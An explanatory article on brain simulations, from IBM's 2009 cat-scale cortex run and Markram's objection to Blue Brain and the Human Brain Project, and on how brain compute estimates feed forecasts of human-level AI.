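# Brain simulation claims and compute-based forecasts of human-level AI

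## What a brain simulation computes and how forecasts use it

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how the electrical activity of a network of model nerve cells changes over time. Since 2009, research teams have announced simulations at the scale of a cat, monkey or human brain, and of the whole brain of a fruit fly, but neuroscientists have disputed what these announcements show. Separately, some forecasts of human-level AI start with an estimate of how much computing would match the human brain, and use it to estimate the year in which developers could train an AI of similar ability. Nobody has settled how much of the biology a program must include to do what the brain does, and both the simulations and the forecasts depend on the answer.

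### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries them away. Carlsmith (2020) describes how these parts work together in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep a voltage difference between inside and outside. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down.

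Modellers usually reduce the size of that push to one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. An excitatory synapse brings the receiving neuron closer to firing, and an inhibitory one takes it further away. Weights change with activity, and neuroscientists think much of learning and memory consists of these changes. Carlsmith also lists signals that this simple account leaves out: chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter whole groups of neurons, direct electrical links between cells, and possible contributions from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

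The usual count of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, supports 61 to 73 billion. Synapses are harder to count. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the common figure of some 100 trillion, but *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) in the cerebral cortex alone, and Carlsmith cites one estimate of a quadrillion synapses for the whole brain. The uncertainty about neurons changes an estimate of computing power by less than a factor of two, while the uncertainty about synapses can change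 it by up to a factor of ten.

### One step of a model neuron

The simplest models in wide use are point neurons, which treat the cell as a single spot with no branches. The commonest of them is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter, derives it from an electrical circuit: the membrane stores charge like a capacitor and leaks it like a resistor. One equation describes the voltage v:

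τ × dv/dt = g − (v − E)

Here E is the resting voltage, g is the combined effect of recent incoming spikes, and τ is the time constant, which sets how fast the voltage returns to rest when no spikes arrive. When v crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes, and v then resets to a set value.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, a 2024 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses this equation to model 127,400 fruit fly neurons. In the model, the resting voltage is −52 millivolts (mV), the threshold is −45 mV and τ is 20 milliseconds. A spike through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 mV to g.

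Suppose a neuron stands at −45.2 mV, which is 6.8 mV above rest, and spikes have just arrived through 40 excitatory synapses, so that g is 40 × 0.275 = 11 mV. For a time step of one millisecond, the program computes:

change in v = (1/20) × (11 − 6.8) = 0.21 mV

new v = −45.2 + 0.21 = −44.99 mV

That is just over the threshold, so the program records a spike. It resets the voltage to −52 mV and g to zero, and holds the neuron there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, it adds the spike's effect to the g of every downstream neuron. If the neuron had started at −47 mV, the same input would have raised it only to −46.7 mV. It would not have spiked, and g would have begun to fade. With these settings, a neuron at rest fires only if at least about 160 excitatory synapses deliver input at the same moment.

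The program then repeats these calculations for every neuron at each time step, usually a tenth of a millisecond. A point-neuron simulation of any size consists of this arithmetic and the bookkeeping needed to send spikes between neurons.

### What more detail adds, and what it costs

Such calculations use the FLOP, which is one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time.

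In the example above, the 40 synapses added up to 11 mV regardless of where they were on the cell. In real dendrites location matters, because inputs clustered on one branch can set off a local spike that the same inputs would not if they were spread out. A detailed neuron model tries to capture this by dividing the cell into compartments. For each compartment, it computes the currents through separate kinds of ion channel, normally with equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 from the giant axon of the squid. It then computes the current that flows between neighbouring compartments.

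The extra computation has several sources. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment has at least four changing quantities, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only its voltage, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations contain exponentials, which take many operations each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single compartment needs a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but some models have thousands. A five-compartment neuron therefore needs tens to about a thousand times as much computation as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, excluding synapses, which often take up most of the computing.

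A second drawback of adding mechanisms, and perhaps the greater one, is that each brings parameters that somebody has to measure or guess. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that more detailed ones often have millions. Different parameter values can also produce much the same output, so a good fit to a recording does not prove that the values are the biological ones.

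### Speed, size and the right wiring

Announcements of brain simulations usually include a neuron count and a slowdown factor, which is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain time. The Berkeley fly model takes about five minutes per simulated second on one processor thread, a slowdown factor of about 300. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons at a slowdown factor of 120, according to Schons, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

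A low slowdown factor is an engineering result. *Constructive community race* (2025) follows a model, first published in 2014, of the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. Simulating one second of activity at first took several minutes. Better hardware and software now let the simulation run about ten times faster than real time, a slowdown factor of 0.1, but the model is still of the same circuit. Published factors also do not all cover the same work. The timings in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) generally leave out the copying of spikes from the chips to the host computer.

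Large simulations also spend much of their time moving data, so a slowdown of 120 doesn't mean that the machine had 120 times too few FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange it has grown 1.4-fold.

A simulation's neuron count is a weaker guide than its speed, because the count doesn't show whether the wiring and weights are right or whether the simulation behaves like the animal.

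*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* bases its wiring on biological estimates of how many synapses run from one population of neurons to another. It then distributes those synapses at random over the possible pairs of neurons, so a neuron can end up with a synapse onto itself. The Fudan team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot resolve single neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average. Schons puts that at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

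The fly model is based on much better data, a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) that other scientists had traced from images of a real fly brain. But a connectome usually doesn't include the strength of each synapse, so the Berkeley group gave every synapse the same strength, 0.275 mV up or down. They chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding-related motor neuron to roughly 80% of its maximum.

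The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard cautionary example for simulating behaviour. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Schons argues that modellers lack the data to set the parameters, and that hardware from the 1980s could have simulated the worm's neurons.

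### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. The level of detail refers to the biological mechanisms that the model includes, from only spikes and connections down to molecules.

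Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, and so pass as a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or find that there was none.

In practice, though, people call almost any large network of model neurons a "brain simulation." By the strict definition, many of these networks do not yet qualify as simulations, because nobody has shown that their outputs match those of the brain being modeled. Emulation is a stricter standard still, for which Schons would require at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use. No existing model has all of these.

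### From a brain estimate to a year

AI forecasters are concerned with whether a machine can do the tasks that people do. The machine may work quite differently from a brain, so they don't need an emulation. They use the brain, a physical system that already does these tasks, to estimate how much computing would be enough to match it. The reasoning has four steps.

1. Estimate the FLOP/s sufficient to do what the human brain does, given the right software. This is the brain compute estimate, and it is where neural detail enters.
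2. Use that figure to guess the training compute of a comparable AI, meaning the total FLOP that developers would spend on training it. A biological quantity in this role is a biological anchor.
3. Project how much training compute developers will have in each future year, as chips improve and budgets grow. Many forecasters also credit better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP; training compute multiplied by that gain is effective compute.
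4. Find the year in which the amount available reaches the amount needed.

Some well-known early forecasts, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, concentrated on when computers would equal the brain in raw power. The obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without software, and both men offered further arguments on that point. The second step, estimating training compute, is a more recent response. Training turns computing power and data into software that no one knows how to write by hand, so the estimate gives at least a rough measure of the computation needed to produce the missing software. Training can take far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith's example is the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His own report covers only the first step,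 but it fed into an investigation by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that covered training.

The brain compute estimate in the first step depends heavily on the choice of neural detail, because more detailed model neurons take far more compute to simulate. If the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron captures everything that matters for performing tasks, the estimate is fairly low. If each neuron needs dozens of compartments full of ion channels, the estimate rises by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and if the chemistry inside the cell also matters, it rises much further. The second step usually carries the difference over to the training compute, and so to the forecast date.

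The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to start from opposite defaults. Some started with simple models that had had some success and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started with the brain's full biophysical complexity and wanted a strong reason to leave anything out. Because the evidence is so thin, their conclusions depend a good deal on where they start. Carlsmith warned that anyone who begins with a firm view of the brain's complexity and demands proof to the contrary is unlikely to get it.

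His own question is also easier to answer than it first looks, because he only needs an amount of computing that would be enough with the right software. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether a pile of bricks is enough for a new one. The same number will do, though a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a sound brain estimate leaves open how much less computing an AI built on other principles could need.

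## IBM's cat-scale cortex simulation of 2009 and Markram's objection

On 18 November 2009, IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Dharmendra Modha, who led the work, presented it at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for high-performance computing, the next day. Within a week, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led a competing project in Switzerland, called the announcement a hoax. The two men disagreed about how closely a program must resemble an animal's brain to be named after that animal.

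### The model and the machine

The prize-winning paper, *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Horst Simon and Modha, describes a program called C2. The team ran it on Dawn, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha (2009) writes in *Archives for 2009*, his blog for that year, that the largest network had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. The announcement rounded these figures to 1 billion and 10 trillion. A cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and somewhat more than six trillion synapses, so the claim about size was correct.

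Memory largely determined which animal's cortex the team could claim to match in scale. Describing an earlier rat-scale simulation, Modha (2007) explained that synapses account for most of the storage, computing and communication required, and he limited each synapse to 16 bytes. At that size, 8.61 trillion synapses take up 138 terabytes, nearly all of Dawn's memory. Earlier simulations had also grown with memory, from 40% of a mouse cortex on a 1-terabyte machine in 2006 to a rat-scale cortex on an 8-terabyte machine in 2007.

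The simulation used point neurons, slightly more complex than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons because they also adapted their firing rate. Modha calls them "phenomenological", meaning that their equations imitate a neuron's firing without computing the ion currents behind it. The team modeled the synapses in more biological detail, with four main types of synaptic channel and strengths that changed with activity according to a learning rule. Spikes took time to travel along the simulated axons, and the program advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

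The team based the wiring on statistics from the most detailed study then available of the circuitry in a cat's cortex. The network had roughly the right overall pattern of connections, but it did not copy the wiring of any actual cat. It included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. It did not yet divide the cortex into areas such as visual and motor cortex, or include the long-range connections between them. Modha listed both as work in progress.

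As a test, the team fed in a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the activity spread from one population of neurons to the next. Modha reported that the spread looked remarkably similar to what experimenters see in real brains, but added that the network was only passing the pattern along, not learning it. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep or quiet waking. These similarities are weak biological validation because waves and rhythms are coarse features that many different networks can produce, so matching them can't show that the individual connections are right.

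Published accounts differ on how fast the simulation ran. IBM's press release, *Computer Based on Insights From The Brain Moves Closer to Reality* (2009), called the run "near real-time." On the same day, Modha's blog gave a slowdown factor of 100 to 1,000, and in a passage about future machines it gave 83 for the largest model. Part of the difference may be due to network activity, since a busier network runs more slowly because each spike has to reach thousands of synapses. Even at a factor of 83, simulating one minute of cortical activity would have taken 83 minutes.

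### From "cat-scale" to "a cat's brain"

The press release also made broader claims than the paper about the purpose of the work. It opened with progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition, and it gave the long-term aim as computers that approach "mammalian-scale intelligence." These were goals for a chip that IBM was developing with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. The simulation did not perceive or act. Modha acknowledged this on his blog, joking that the rat-scale simulation did not sniff cheese and the cat-scale one did not chase the rat. He wrote that neuroscience could not yet supply a recipe for wiring up a system that thinks.

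Few readers of the news would have learned that IBM's comparison with a cat's cortex referred to size. Berkeley Lab, which had worked with IBM, at least kept the word "size" in its 2009 headline, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. CRN dropped the word in *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* and reported that the computer was tracing how a cat's thoughts form. Discover reported a simulation with more brainpower than a cat. A month later, a MyJoyOnline columnist noted that many writers had taken IBM to mean that its computers could simulate a cat's thinking power.

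Modha does not seem to have encouraged this confusion in person. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he insisted to every journalist who interviewed him that it was a cat-scale simulation and not a cat brain. But the press release opened with a sentence about cognition, and only the suffix "-scale" made that distinction.

### Markram's letter

Markram addressed his letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to many reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) dates it to 23 November. The letter makes six numbered points of quite different kinds.

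Markram first objects that IBM's neurons are points, with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that they leave out 99.999% of the brain. He also dismisses the synapses as trivial and the learning rule, which he had helped to discover, as a joke in this setting. He is right about the branches and detailed ion channels, and IBM never claimed otherwise. He exaggerates when he says that the model used the simplest possible equation, since the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is simpler. He gives no calculation for the 99.999%. More importantly, he cites no experiments on neurons in the letter, and without them a list of missing parts doesn't show that a brain needs those parts to work.

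His second and third objections are about engineering. He argues that simulations of this type had existed for decades, that his own group had run tens of millions of such points as a mere benchmark four years earlier, and that several existing programs could do what C2 did, given a big enough computer. This is the weakest part of the letter. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was impressed that C2 had spread the work across the processors with a deviation of only 0.3%. Chandler had no obvious reason to flatter IBM, as his university was a subcontractor to two of its competitors in the same DARPA programme. Markram's anger at the Gordon Bell Prize committee was also misplaced, because the prize rewards this sort of engineering and did not endorse the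 comparison with a cat's brain.

Markram's fourth point is that the simulation was "light years away" from a cat brain and did not come close even to an ant's in complexity. The ant comparison is plainly wrong if complexity means size, since IBM's network had more than 12,000 times as many neurons as the Berkeley model of a fruit fly's brain. He may be right if complexity means the detail inside each neuron, but he offers no measure of it. The comparison works best as a remark about behaviour, because an ant finds food and carries it home, while C2 had no body and no task. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that in 2009 nobody had managed to simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

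Next, Markram asserts that no qualified neuroscientist on the planet would agree that this was close to a cat's brain. This is the closest he comes to discussing the evidence, and he appeals to authority instead of making an argument. He does not address the team's reported comparisons with recordings, although they were open to serious criticism. He could have asked which results would have changed if the network had used a rat's wiring statistics, or which result would have counted as a failure.

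In his sixth point, Markram asks a related question about where Modha got the labels "mouse, rat, cat, primate, human." They stood for sizes. This complaint, like the charges of "mass deception" and a "PR stunt," concerns the publicity, where Markram's case is stronger. IBM's release described a run at least 83 times slower than real time as near real-time, and it talked about cognition when presenting a study of network activity. But "hoax" implies that the team faked or concealed something, and Modha published the model's limits on the day of the announcement.

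### A rival's complaint, and calmer ones

Markram had a stake in the dispute. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes, gives the background in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book. IBM and Markram's institution in Lausanne became partners in 2005, when they agreed to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer under the name Blue Brain. The relationship soured when Modha began a competing project inside IBM. In his letter, Markram refers to an earlier quarrel over Modha's mouse-scale announcement in 2007. Markram had also told a lecture audience in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years.

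None of this makes Markram's objections false, but Seung argues that they also apply to his own project. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain, so the public needs some way to tell a good simulation from a meaningless one. Markram's project had no well-defined criterion of success either. Its neurons were far more realistic than IBM's, but it lacked a map of the real connections and placed synapses by chance where simulated branches touched. The press was no more demanding of him than of Modha. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) reported in passing that his team had "successfully simulated" a slice of rat brain, without explaining how anyone had judged the success.

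The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski took a similar line in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He placed the two projects at opposite extremes, one of simplicity and one of realism. Simplified neurons might leave out something essential, but the biological details are almost endless and many are unknown. Neither simulation had senses or movement, and both lacked parts such as the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. To Sejnowski, their activity looked much more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. (The IBM logo was an input of a sort, but the team delivered it straight into the network and not through anything resembling an eye.)

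Sejnowski also proposed that Modha and Markram compare their models directly, which might show how much function is lost when neurons and circuits are simplified. The idea was sensible and more useful than the letter, but Sejnowski's own criticism pointed to a problem with it. Researchers can measure lost function only in a model that has some function, and neither simulation produced any behaviour, so they could have compared little more than patterns of activity.

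### The forecast for 2019

Alongside the cat-scale result, IBM gave a date for the human brain. Modha's blog predicted that a near real-time, human-scale simulation might become possible in 2019, on a supercomputer with 4 petabytes of memory (4,000 terabytes) and a speed of 1 exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 FLOP/s. The team got the year by extending the trend in supercomputer speeds since the early 1990s for another ten years. The requirements came from the cat-scale run. The team put the model at 4.5% of the human cerebral cortex and Dawn's speed at 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Its slowdown factor of 83 then gives:

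speed for this model in real time = 0.5 × 10^15 × 83 = 4.15 × 10^16 FLOP/s

speed for a human-scale model = 4.15 × 10^16 ÷ 0.045 = 9.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

memory for a human-scale model = 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes

Those figures are IBM's, rounded up slightly. The forecast covered only the hardware for such a simulation, not when one would think or behave like a person, and it was somewhat early. No one ran a human-scale simulation in real time in 2019, and the first supercomputer to pass 1 exaFLOP/s on the standard ranking test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022. Even the Fudan team's 2024 run was 120 times slower than real time, though it would count as "near real-time" as IBM's 2009 press release used the term.

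### A hundred trillion synapses in 2012

By synapse count alone, IBM reached human scale seven years ahead of its own forecast. In October 2012 it ran a network on Sequoia, a newer Livermore supercomputer with about 1.57 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012), a short report named after its target number of synapses, reports that the network had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Each experiment simulated 500 milliseconds of activity, which took about 13 minutes at that speed.

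*Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes a new program that simulates TrueNorth, the chip IBM was designing for DARPA, rather than a bigger version of the cat-scale model. The chip consists of small units called cores. Each core has 256 input lines that cross 256 neurons in a grid, and the synapse at each crossing is either on or off. Once per millisecond, the core checks which input lines carry a spike. A spike adds to the voltage of every neuron with an "on" synapse on that line. The rest of the step is the usual leaky integrate-and-fire cycle.

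The design explains why the network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain. A TrueNorth neuron has 256 synapses, while Preissl and colleagues assume 10,000 for a real one. The synapse count is also generous. Sequoia simulated 2.084 billion cores, and 2.084 billion × 256 × 256 comes to 137 trillion, so the total includes every crossing in every grid, whether the synapse there is on or off. Each simulated synapse held a single bit, whereas C2's synapses had several channel types and could learn. Using single bits also saved memory. At 16 bytes each, 137 trillion synapses would have needed 2.2 petabytes, more than Sequoia had.

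The team based the long-distance wiring on a map of connections between regions of the macaque brain. They assigned connections within each of 77 regions by probability.

Wong and colleagues were careful this time about what they claimed, stating in their introduction that they have "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." They had simulated a computer design, at a size that DARPA had chosen with the human synapse count in mind. Modha repeated the statement in his blog post *10^14* (2012), under the heading "Clarification", and Preissl and colleagues wrote that modelling the brain was not their goal. Had IBM put a sentence like that at the top of its 2009 release, Markram would have lost his best argument. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) reported the disclaimer, but only after calling the run the most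 powerful brain simulation ever. It also gave the number of neurons as 10 billion, which was DARPA's target and not the size of the network.

### What the multiplication measures

As an estimate of brain compute, IBM's exaFLOP/s figure depends on the synapse count and slowdown one assumes. The calculation divides the machine's speed by the fraction of the brain simulated and multiplies the result by the slowdown. IBM's figure of 4.5% for the fraction simulated implies about 190 trillion synapses in the human cortex. With the common figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain, the requirement falls to 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and with a quadrillion it rises to 4.8 × 10^18. If the slowdown factor was 1,000, the top of the range on Modha's blog, all of these figures are 12 times higher.

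A bigger problem appears when the same sum is done for both IBM runs. Sequoia's speed was about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

| | Cat-scale run, 2009 | TrueNorth run, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Slowdown factor | 83 | 1,542 |
| Speed needed for real time (FLOP/s) | 4.2 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| The same, per synapse | 4,800 | 180,000 |
| The same, per neuron | 26 million | 47 million |
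| Scaled to 100 trillion synapses (FLOP/s) | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The 2012 synapses were far simpler than those of 2009, yet by this calculation each one needed 37 times as much computing. The difference reflects how the two programs worked, not how brains work. The TrueNorth network had about 20 times as many neurons for each synapse, and the computer had to update all of them. Scaling by neurons instead of synapses brings the two runs within a factor of two, but the biology doesn't require that choice. The calculation also counts the time the processors spent waiting for data, and a one-bit synapse hardly needs decimal arithmetic.

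Modha later calculated that a computer running the 2012 simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, while a brain uses 20 watts. He was arguing for new kinds of chip. The comparison fairly describes how poorly the program suited the computer it ran on, but it doesn't measure how much computing a brain does.

If a program running on Dawn had controlled a robot cat that hunted as well as a real one, the computing it used would have been an upper limit on what a cat's hunting requires, even if the code was wasteful. C2 did nothing that a cat does, so it sets no such limit. A working version might need the branches and ion channels that Markram said were missing, and therefore far more computing. Or a much simpler program might be able to hunt, in which case the exaFLOP/s figure was too high.

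## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Unlike IBM, Markram planned to start small. In 2005 he launched Blue Brain at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) to build a tiny piece of cortex from neurons with realistic branches and ion channels, check it against living tissue, and only then make it bigger. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was possible within ten years, but nobody has yet built one. The record of Blue Brain, and of the much larger Human Brain Project that grew out of it, gives a fairly good idea of why the forecast failed.

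### The case for detail first

A neuron has millions of ion channels, and probably no two neurons have exactly the same set. Nobody could model a brain this way if every cell needed its own measurements. But Seung explains in his Scientific American excerpt that neurons come in types, and cells of one type generally behave alike, so a modeller can study a sample of each type, build a model for the type and reuse it.

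Markram wanted to treat connections in the same way. In remarks that New Atlas reported in 2009, he said his team had to go beyond cataloguing and discover "the rules of connectivity." A computer could then use the types and the rules to fill in all the neurons and synapses that nobody had recorded. According to Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, he and his students had been collecting data on the rat cortex since the 1990s, including results from some 20,000 experiments.

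He also had a medical argument for including so much detail. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* recounts that he told his 2009 audience that mental disorders affect two billion people and that the drugs for them are largely empirical. Many of those drugs act on ion channels and receptors, and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron model includes almost none of these. Medical researchers therefore have a good reason to want detailed neuron models, but this argument doesn't show that a machine needs them to perform the same tasks as a brain.

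Markram had much less evidence for the date. In 2006 he had said that Blue Brain "may not be completed in our lifetime," according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. Three years later he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that "we can do it in 10 years," Fildes reported in the BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. By then his team had simulated parts of a rat's brain. The model had 10,000 neurons, each needing about as much computing power as a laptop, according to New Atlas. A human brain has 8.6 million times as many neurons. Buying more computers would close most of that gap if types and rules were enough, but otherwise every new brain region would need years of new experiments.

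### The rat cortex of 2015

Blue Brain published its first major result in October 2015, ten years after the project began. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats, in an area that receives touch signals from the hind limb. The model contains about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

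The team recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were stained well enough to be sorted by shape, and the team could trace 1,009 in three dimensions. They also injected current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted them by how they fired. The team identified 55 types by shape and 11 by firing pattern, which occurred in 207 combinations. For each combination, a program spread 13 classes of ion channel over a traced neuron and adjusted their densities until the model fired like the recorded cells.

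Nobody had a connectome of this tissue, so the team generated the wiring. They placed the neurons in the volume and found about 638 million contacts, or spots where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. Real neurons form synapses at only a small share of these spots. The program therefore deleted some contacts at random, removed connections with too few contacts, and then removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses and the number per connection matched measurements. About 6% of the original contacts remained.

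The synapses required more guesswork. The 207 types of neuron can form 27,625 types of connection, far more than any laboratory could test. Experiments on a few of them suggested four rules for whether a synapse gets stronger or weaker when it fires repeatedly, and a fifth rule assigned the most common behaviour to every remaining connection. Published synapse strengths produced responses that were too weak, so the team raised them, roughly threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. The team had no measured strengths for the vast majority of connection types, so it used averages from broader classes.

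Building the model exposed errors in the existing data. Published neuron densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too low to account for the number of synapses, so the team counted again in six animals and got about 109,000. A modeller who needed only a rough number of point neurons would have had little reason to check. Finding such errors is probably the best argument for detailed modelling, even if nobody learns anything about thinking from the finished simulation.

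The team tested the model against data they had not used to build it, with mixed results. For ten types of connection, simulated and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model implied 184 million synapses in the volume, including those from axons that enter from outside, and a separate electron microscope study gave 182 million. But four-fifths of the 184 million came from multiplying the free length of dendrite by an assumed density of synapses, so the match is little evidence that the model connects the right neurons to each other.

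In a larger simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons, the network produced slow bursts of activity about once a second, as experimenters had seen in real slices. Markram also said in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* that simulated whisker movements gave the same results as real experiments. The team stressed that they had not tuned any parameters to get the network results. The claim is fair, because they had adjusted the synapse strengths to fit single connections and not the whole network's behaviour, and it makes the agreement with experiments more meaningful than IBM's. But slow bursts, like IBM's rhythms, are weak evidence that the wiring is right.

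Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, criticized the model built by Markram's team, telling Scientific American that "the complexity of the model far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured." Eliasmith had a stake in a competing approach. His group's 2012 model, Spaun, used 2.5 million much simpler neurons and could do a few small tasks, such as copying handwritten digits. His criticism is still strong. To answer it, Markram's team would have had to find some behavior of real tissue that their model reproduces but a version with point neurons does not.

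The model also left out glia, blood vessels and plasticity (the way connections change with experience). It was cut off from the rest of the brain, which supplies about 80% of the synapses on its neurons. To simulate spontaneous activity, the team had to artificially push the neurons' voltage closer to the firing threshold.

Later versions of the Blue Brain model still lack most of their synapses. The one used in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* has 211,712 neurons, and the simulation injects random noise into every cell body to make up for the missing input. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer model's physiology. One reviewer of that paper pointed to highly synchronised activity that "also could be called epileptic-like." After the revisions, the reviewer wrote that most of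 the limitations remained but that the team now acknowledged them much better.

### The open letter of 2014

Markram had already lost control of the larger Human Brain Project by the time the 2015 paper appeared. The European Commission had chosen it in January 2013 as one of two "flagship" research programmes, each supposed to receive about €1 billion over ten years. It started that October, with Markram as leader and EPFL as coordinator. He said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which in effect moved the date he had given in 2009 to 2023.

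In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee planned a second phase without the project's cognitive neuroscience programme, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course," that its approach was too narrow and that its management lacked openness. They asked for a transparent review and, if the Commission could not provide one, for the money to go to ordinary neuroscience grants. They also pledged not to apply for the partner projects that were supposed to raise about half the budget. The letter had more than 150 signatures at first and over 750 by September.

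The signatories said little about simulation itself, and they had an interest in where the money went. Frégnac and Laurent, who had both signed up to the project, made the scientific case more fully in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014). They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The project had no connectome to guide the wiring and, worse in their view, no biological hypotheses to test. Supporters often pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles, and that neither was true of the Human Brain Project. They are right, because geneticists knew what a finished genome would look like, but nobody had said how to recognise a finished brain simulation.

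New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* carried the project's reply, which said its members were "saddened" and invited the critics to talk. The project described its purpose as building technologies that all neuroscientists would find useful, a much more modest aim than simulating a human brain, and said that it was "not a funding mechanism."

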